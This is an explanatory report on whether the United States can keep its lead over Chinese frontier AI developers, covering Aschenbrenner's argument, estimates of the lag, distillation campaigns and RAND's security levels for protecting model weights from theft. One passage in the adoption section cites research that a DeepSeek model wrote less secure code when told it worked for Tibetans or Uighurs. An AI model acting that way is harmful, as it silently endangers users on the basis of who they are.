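# Can the United States keep its lead in frontier AI? Theft, export controls, secrecy and control of the government

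## The argument for guarding the American lead

A handful of American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most estimates in late 2026 put Chinese companies about six or seven months behind. Whether the United States can keep that lead, and how it should try, has become a question of national security policy. Officials, executives and researchers have proposed tighter security against spies, limits on who may use the best models, controls on chip sales and more secrecy about research. Most of these proposals rest on an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024.

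### Terms and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by having computers adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights form one large file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips.

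Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, or for training equally good ones with less compute. A researcher can carry one in her head, so it need not be stored on a server. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and an internal model is one that a company has trained and uses but has not released. The lead is the number of months between an American model reaching some capability and the best Chinese models reaching it.

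The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). The Chinese developers include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, also count Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, among the companies closing in. Most Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, which has won them users everywhere, including in the United States, but little money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Chinese developers are also short of chips. The same article puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

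### Ways to lose a lead

A company can catch up with a rival without breaking into its servers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, meets less wind and keeps pace with far less effort. The article calls this "drafting", a term that covers much more than distillation.

| Way of losing the lead | What the follower gains | Usual remedy |
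|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working copy of the model | Security at companies and data centres |
| Leaks of methods, through spies, gossip or hired staff | A better training recipe | Vetting, and fewer people in the know |
| Distillation | Training data that carries the stronger model's skills | Limits on access to models |
| Published papers and blog posts | Promising ideas to try | Less publication |
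| Imitation of efficiency gains that the leader has already proven | The same result for less compute | Secrecy about what worked |
| Later purchase of the same training data and practice tasks | The same training for less money | No obvious one |
| Smuggled chips, or chips rented through foreign cloud companies | Compute | Export controls and rules on renting |

Distillation is the channel the American government has lately complained about most openly. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of running large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese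 developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

Some channels can help a rival much more than others. Buying older training data keeps a follower close, but only if there is a leader to follow. Stolen weights could do more. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use it to build its successor, even from far behind. Compute matters to every row of the table, since stolen weights or training methods are of little use without the machines to exploit them.

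### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, he says for showing a safety document to outside experts. He launched an investment fund alongside the essay, so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in fast AI progress. His argument has five premises.

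1. Advanced AI will decide military power.
2. The United States is ahead in building it.
3. A rival can take the weights or the methods for far less than they cost to develop.
4. The companies will not protect them unaided.
5. A longer lead leaves more time to make the technology safe.

He concluded that the government must help to secure both weights and methods, and soon.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military claim in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes this to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so that a lead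 of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. He even expects the leading country to be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces with better sensors and swarms of tiny drones.

This is the most speculative part of the case. The coalition had already deployed its weapons, whereas a country that leads in AI models has a lead in software, which it must still turn into sensors, drones and factories. Aschenbrenner grants that frictions could slow that process. A reader who believes only that AI will matter a great deal to armies and hackers will still want to protect the lead, but should accept smaller sacrifices to do so.

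The American lead seemed safe enough in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American companies, and he expected the gap to grow because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. But he did not expect the lead to last by itself, and he saw China's way back into the race as being to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

His most concrete argument is about theft. A model's weights are a file, and copying that file costs almost nothing compared with training the model. He also made a rough calculation of what secret methods are worth. Better algorithms had been raising the effective value of compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of 3. At that rate, two years of methods that a rival lacks are worth a tenfold increase in chips, and four years are worth a hundredfold increase. He guessed that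 export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of chips, tools or technology abroad) had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers by perhaps a factor of 3, which one year's leaked methods could cancel. The calculation overstates the value of secrecy because it assumes that the rival discovers nothing on its own in the meantime.

Some critics reply that stolen methods are useless without the tacit skill of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs but lack the methods, which a defector could pass on in an hour-long call. He was clearly right about the engineers' skill, judging by the models that Chinese companies have since trained.

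He says companies fail to protect such valuable assets because they are competing with one another. If security measures slow one company's research by 10%, that company may lose ground to its American rivals, although he thinks the country would be far better off keeping 90% of its speed as an advantage than losing all of it to theft. He allows that private firms can keep secrets from ordinary competitors, as trading houses do even though an hour of loose talk would wipe out their profits, but he doubts that they can keep them from a foreign intelligence service that has made theft its first priority. His evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably get the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them. Later reporting is consistent with that estimate. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that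 OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of five levels on a protection scale from the research organisation RAND, a claim that Reuters could not verify, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

The premise about safety has spread most widely. Aschenbrenner wrote that a careful developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that it can control its systems, but one with a two-month lead could not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and reports that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, the pause that justified the lead will never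 happen.

### What each remedy is for

Company security, staff vetting and secrecy about research address the premise that theft is cheap by making it more expensive. Limits on access are meant to stop distillation, which copies a model through its answers. Aschenbrenner listed only weights and algorithmic secrets as assets to protect, and did not mention distillation. Government help with security addresses the premise that companies will not act without it. Only a government can imprison people for leaking, impose intensive vetting or share the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

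Chip controls preserve the American advantage itself and limit what a thief can do with what he has stolen. Supporters of guarding the lead disagree about how much these controls matter. Aschenbrenner thought that algorithmic secrets mattered more than the chip controls of the day. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic repeated the point in a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, describing compute as the most important ingredient of the democracies' position.

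None of the remedies affects whether the military premise is true. If it is badly wrong, all of them lose much of their purpose, even if commercial reasons for them remain.

### The premise about government

The argument also assumes that the American government can be trusted with the result, a premise not listed among the five because Aschenbrenner mostly takes it for granted. In *IV. The Project*, he describes a role for the state that goes well beyond help with security. He forecasts a government project by 2027 or 2028 that absorbs the leading companies, perhaps through contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and says the country will need the government for this "regardless of the Administration".

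His reason is that courts, laws, elected bodies and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American power for two centuries, while the special governing arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". This argument has some force against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but it is much weaker as a case for trusting whoever holds office. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that a ruler with robotic soldiers and police would no longer need to fear coups or popular revolts, and that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power. Such machines would remove the safeguard that generals who refuse illegal orders help provide. He proposes Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, but admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how its checks and balances would work.

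### What has changed since 2024

The essay had a large effect on policy debate. By the account in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it brought into the mainstream the idea of a government crash programme, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, has formally recommended. Its dated forecasts have fared unevenly. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked them against events up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and Washington had loosened chip controls. (It has since tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers.)

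The government has so far set up something more modest than a national project, though Aschenbrenner's deadline for one has not yet passed. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to reach out to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate task force that the Justice Department set up in November to act against foreign states and criminals who try to compromise American AI.

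Some of his other predictions have proved less accurate. He expected open-weight models to trail the frontier by a couple of years, but Chinese ones trail it by months. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, which would favour China, but Qian finds that advanced chips and memory still hold China back. He also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to Beijing within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. Chinese models have not caught up, so either the decisive methods did not leak or Chinese companies lacked the chips to make full use of them, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

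Judging the case as it stands now means answering these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How large is the lead, and how does it change once internal models count?
2. Can companies protect weights from a state that badly wants them, and at what cost to their own speed?
3. Can they protect methods, which employees take with them to the next job?
4. Can a company sell access to a model and still prevent rivals from training on its answers?
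5. Do chip controls hold Chinese developers back, and for how long?
6. How many months would all this add to the lead, and what would the United States do with them?
7. What deserves secrecy, and from whom: foreign governments only, or Congress and the American public as well?
8. Who would command the government that ends up holding the technology, and what could stop that person from abusing it?

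## How to measure the lead

Published estimates of the lead differ in the tests they use, the models they compare and how close two scores must be to count as a match.

### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model to all the scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

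To compare the two countries, Epoch AI repeats three steps for every day since 2023:

1. Take the highest-scoring Chinese model released by that day.
2. Find the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.
3. Count the time between the two days.

The gap between US and Chinese models averaged seven months up to December 2025. It ranged from a minimum of four months to a peak of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

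For example, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.3. The best American score was 156.2 in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March, so Kimi K3 arrived 4.4 months after an American model first beat its score. On 15 July, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was still the best Chinese model, the same rule gave a lag of 7.1 months. By 1 September, with no stronger Chinese model in the data, the lag had risen again to 5.9 months.

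The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when a strong Chinese model comes out. It is unusually small in the week of such a release, so an average over several months is a safer measure. Kimi K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's range of 154.7 to 159.7 would put the July lag anywhere from under three months to over five, even if the American scores were exact.

Some estimates give the gap in index points, which can be converted into time by dividing by the rate at which the frontier advances. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points. At about 15 points a year, that gap is 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months. At 14 points a year, the slope Epoch fitted to its data in September, it is 6.9 months.

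Epoch AI measured the gap in days on the same models and got only four months. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs, which is a generous definition. When it required a strictly higher score, the gap rose to six months. The four-month figure also compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Most leading open models are Chinese, but Alibaba has not released the weights of some strong models, and OpenAI and Google have published open models.

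### Estimates from 2026

In December 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. It said researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on computing power alone, and attributed the difference to distillation.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). The two models also score similarly on the ECI, with 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. But a better Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had come out four days before DeepSeek's and was only about five months behind by Epoch's scores and counting rule, so testing one company's model can overstate the whole country's lag.

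CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Decoder reported that range in an article on cyber skills, and NDTV names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Tom's Hardware gave later figures in a November article, citing Mozilla on open models in general and Epoch on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The article also includes a forecast that limits on chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

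One estimate from the week of Kimi K3's release is much lower than the rest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed the model on two indexes, the ECI and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and got very different lags.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | China and the US, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
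| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, ECI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
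| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | China and the US, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Six to seven months is a fair estimate of the US lead in released models at the end of 2026. But the low Artificial Analysis figure needs an explanation because it supports the claim that the lead has already gone.

### Why test scores mislead

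That claim spread quickly in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models, in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

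Kimi K3 was at the frontier in designing web pages and in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, so scaling01 reads it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered hacking, biology or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

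The gap was also wide in hacking, the skill that worries security officials most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests in which each model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target. The best American models did this in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to a small, poorly defended network. The two institutes called the results preliminary and did not convert them into a lead in months.

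Chinese models also tend to do better on tests that their developers could see in advance. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI found a lag of eight months on a list that included private tests. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in three mathematics competitions, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI is not neutral, since its parent department also runs the chip controls. But it settled its list of tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark to rule out mistakes in its set-up.

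Epoch AI sees the same pattern in open models generally and thinks their developers probably tune them harder for public tests. Distillation may also contribute, because a distilled model could learn the kinds of task that appear in the stronger model's answers and do worse on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Nobody has yet separated the two causes.

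Test conditions also affect the measured lead. Models are tested inside software called a harness, which supplies tools and instructions and limits how much text the model may produce. CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known test of software repair tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the harnesses differ. It gave all models comparable conditions. A company that tests its own model in a harness tuned for it, then quotes a rival's score from a plainer harness, could make its lag look months shorter than it is. In the hacking tests, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, so those results show what the companies' own staff could do with the models, not what an ordinary customer could.

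Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench test at a record low of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4.

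A small gap in scores can mean a long delay, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 96% for GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the Chinese model made two and a half times as many mistakes. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting 65 points for the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index and 47 for the best Chinese one. In the meantime, American companies had released new models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

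All these methods measure how old the American models are that China can now match. scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to match the best American model of the day, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and got a longer lead. His trend line for Chinese models reaches Mythos's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This estimate depends on an extrapolation and on his own estimate of Mythos's score, since Epoch had not rated the model. It is still the more relevant measure for anyone judging how long an American advantage will last.

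### Models that companies keep to themselves

Every estimate in the table compares released models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that American companies test and refine each major model internally for months before releasing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and it planned to hold that model back for months. Delaney and Acharya expected such delays to grow, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its competitors cannot use it.

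One can correct the public lag for these delays:

real lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, guessed in 2025 that American companies' internal models are three to nine months ahead of their public ones. If Chinese companies release their models without delay, and their public models trail American ones by 6.5 months, the actual lag would be 9.5 to 15.5 months.

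Mythos Preview is newer evidence about the American delay. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not make it publicly available. Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, came out on 9 June. Counted to that date, the delay was about three and a half months, near the low end of Kokotajlo's guess. This is only one model from one company, but the upper half of his range now looks less likely for a typical model.

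The Chinese delay cannot be zero, since every developer needs some time to test and package a model. But it may well be short, because Chinese companies build their reputations on open releases and, with few chips, have less capacity to use a strong model for their own research. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could add about another month to the American delay.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, is less sure. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, he called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best models, because Chinese developers may have very good ones in private. He offered no evidence of such models, and public tests could not detect them. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, which fits either view. Zhipu's private models are now further ahead of its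 public ones if it only lacks the chips to serve finished models to customers, but it has fallen further behind if it cannot finish training them.

If Chinese companies hold models back for one or two months, the real lag is 7.5 to 14.5 months based on Kokotajlo's range, and eight or nine months based on the delay observed with Mythos and Fable. About nine months seems the most defensible single figure, although it would be wrong if China had a strong secret project.

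The public lag is the better guide to what Chinese companies and hackers can do with the models now available to them. The internal lag matters more for a race to automate AI research, because the companies would use a system capable of this themselves before selling it. It also matters for theft, since Delaney and Acharya argue that a country wanting to draw level would have to steal an internal model soon after training. By the time a model is released, the company usually has a newer one.

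### Adoption, price and reach

So far the measure of leadership has been who builds the strongest model. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China appears to have a different goal (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). In his account, American companies want the most capable system regardless of cost, hoping for AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, while Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, so they offer free ones that are good enough for many purposes.

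Lohn accepted that Chinese models were about half a year behind, but thought they could still do damage because cheap alternatives take customers from American companies and weaken the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. He said that even large American firms use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

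Beijing's behaviour partly supports him. It blocks American AI services, and in April, months after Washington had loosened its controls, Chinese companies had still not bought any of the newly permitted chips. A government that cared only about reaching the frontier first would probably do neither. But Lohn also described billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, efforts to recruit foreign experts and distillation of American models, and he said China had mixed incentives to steal the technology. Kimi K3 is also evidence against a sharp division. It has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any earlier open-weight model, and a company content with "good enough" would probably not have built it.

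Chinese companies have an advantage on price. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than American ones and performed worse. By May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and ranked above it in Arena's general text comparison.

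The figures for adoption are more mixed. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. It concedes that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. American companies are well ahead among consumers. 80,000 Hours gives ByteDance's chatbot about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. According to The Business Times, the Bloomberg Intelligence report that found a record-low gap in scores also warned that China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030, with more than 1,100 language models competing for its home market.

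Qian argues that much of this has little to do with who leads at the frontier. She thinks Americans keep adding new areas in which China might be winning, many of which don't matter for frontier progress. Her point holds for Aschenbrenner's military argument, because an army gains little from the popularity of its country's chatbots. But the wide use of Chinese models also affects security. Lohn cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. If software around the world depends on such models, such flaws will spread even while the models remain half a year behind.

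Restricting American open-weight releases to protect the lead could also reduce the reach of American models. Just Security opposes such restrictions because universities, startups and governments that cannot build their own frontier models would turn to Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would probably not slow down.

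## Protecting model weights from theft

### What a thief gets and what he lacks

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the most expensive part of the work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs chips and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which he may be able to infer from the weights file. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the limits and monitoring that the company imposes on its customers.

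A thief might still be short of chips. In remarks leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so this shortage would not stop a spy agency from using a stolen model to look for flaws in software. It would matter much more in Aschenbrenner's worst case, the theft of a model that can do AI research, because the thief would want to run thousands of copies. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total, Transformer reports. Beijing could narrow that gap by pooling the chips of several companies.

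The file also leaves out most of the methods used to make the model, which RAND considers harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely. A stolen model also becomes outdated. If China is about nine months behind once internal models are counted, a Chinese spy who copied a company's best internal model just after training would close that gap at once. The company's next model would put China behind again, unless China used the stolen model to help build a successor or stole another copy. A spy who keeps access for years is therefore much more dangerous than one who steals a single file.

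### How RAND built its five levels

RAND drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six worked on information security for the government. The others were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states. They listed 38 ways an attacker could get model weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing login credentials, breaking the access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or data, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. They included an attack if someone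 had demonstrably used it on a real system, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several of those experts vouched for cases that were not public.

The experts scored each attack for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic protection. For example, RAND (2024) said in its press release that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures summarize expert opinion rather than counts of real attacks.

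RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest level where it would be needed, based on which attackers could carry out the attack it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, limited access rights, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
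| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, restrictive software between staff and weights, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

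Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A company cannot make up for weakness in one category with strength in another, because however well it guards its data centre, a thief could still steal a spare copy of the weights from an ordinary server.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses. Because RAND defines every level by the attacker it should stop, the measures will also have to change as attackers improve.

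### What SL4 and SL5 would take

Up to SL3, a company can rely mainly on good software, careful procedures and a small number of people with access. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the critical points and calls for protection in hardware. One measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The size of the file helps because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, as the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

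Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, and sending it through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 32 days. But a data centre that serves a million people at once, each receiving 100 bytes of text a second, has to send out 100 megabytes a second, and at that speed the whole file could leave in under eight hours. On these figures, such limits suit an internal model much better than a commercial one. This may be one reason why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about them. Some called the limits very useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and disruptive.

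SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it in 2024 but did not consider it ready for large-scale use. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks on their chips. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them well in advance.

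RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include government specialists and security staff from AI companies. The task force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly concerned with protecting a company close to fully automating AI research, whose most valuable models would be internal ones.

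In the draft, such a company does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only code the company has tested and approved. Large transfers out of an enclave must be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices. The buildings follow government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. Only people who have passed the strictest of five grades of vetting may enter unescorted, and at least two must be present.

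It is unclear how many employees would have to work like this. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that SL5 would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. The Task Force's draft looks more demanding, because it requires every place from which staff can reach the isolated research network to meet the building rules, even places far from an enclave.

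Thiergart and colleagues also left some large problems open. The draft might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and one speculative workaround is for couriers to carry the updates between sites once a day. They do not know whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a capable state. That doubt has since become more pressing. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. An isolated company must also keep bringing in outside data, and nobody has a reliable way to find attacks hidden in it.

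A company that sells access to a model must also connect it to the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to do this and be certain that nobody could extract the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites for running finished models. Builders could start on these sites today with proven technology, but the sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For the foreseeable future, SL5 is a way to protect internal models, which are also the most valuable to thieves.

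SL3 is much closer than the higher levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns it into 262 specific controls, which RAND thinks a company could introduce in six to 12 months. It is doubtful whether the higher levels will arrive in time. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warned that secure data centres take years to build while models advance in months.

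### Where the companies stand

Companies' public commitments range from protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, to nothing at all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks.

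The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 relied on unspecified security reviews to put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers. RAND did not respond to Reuters.

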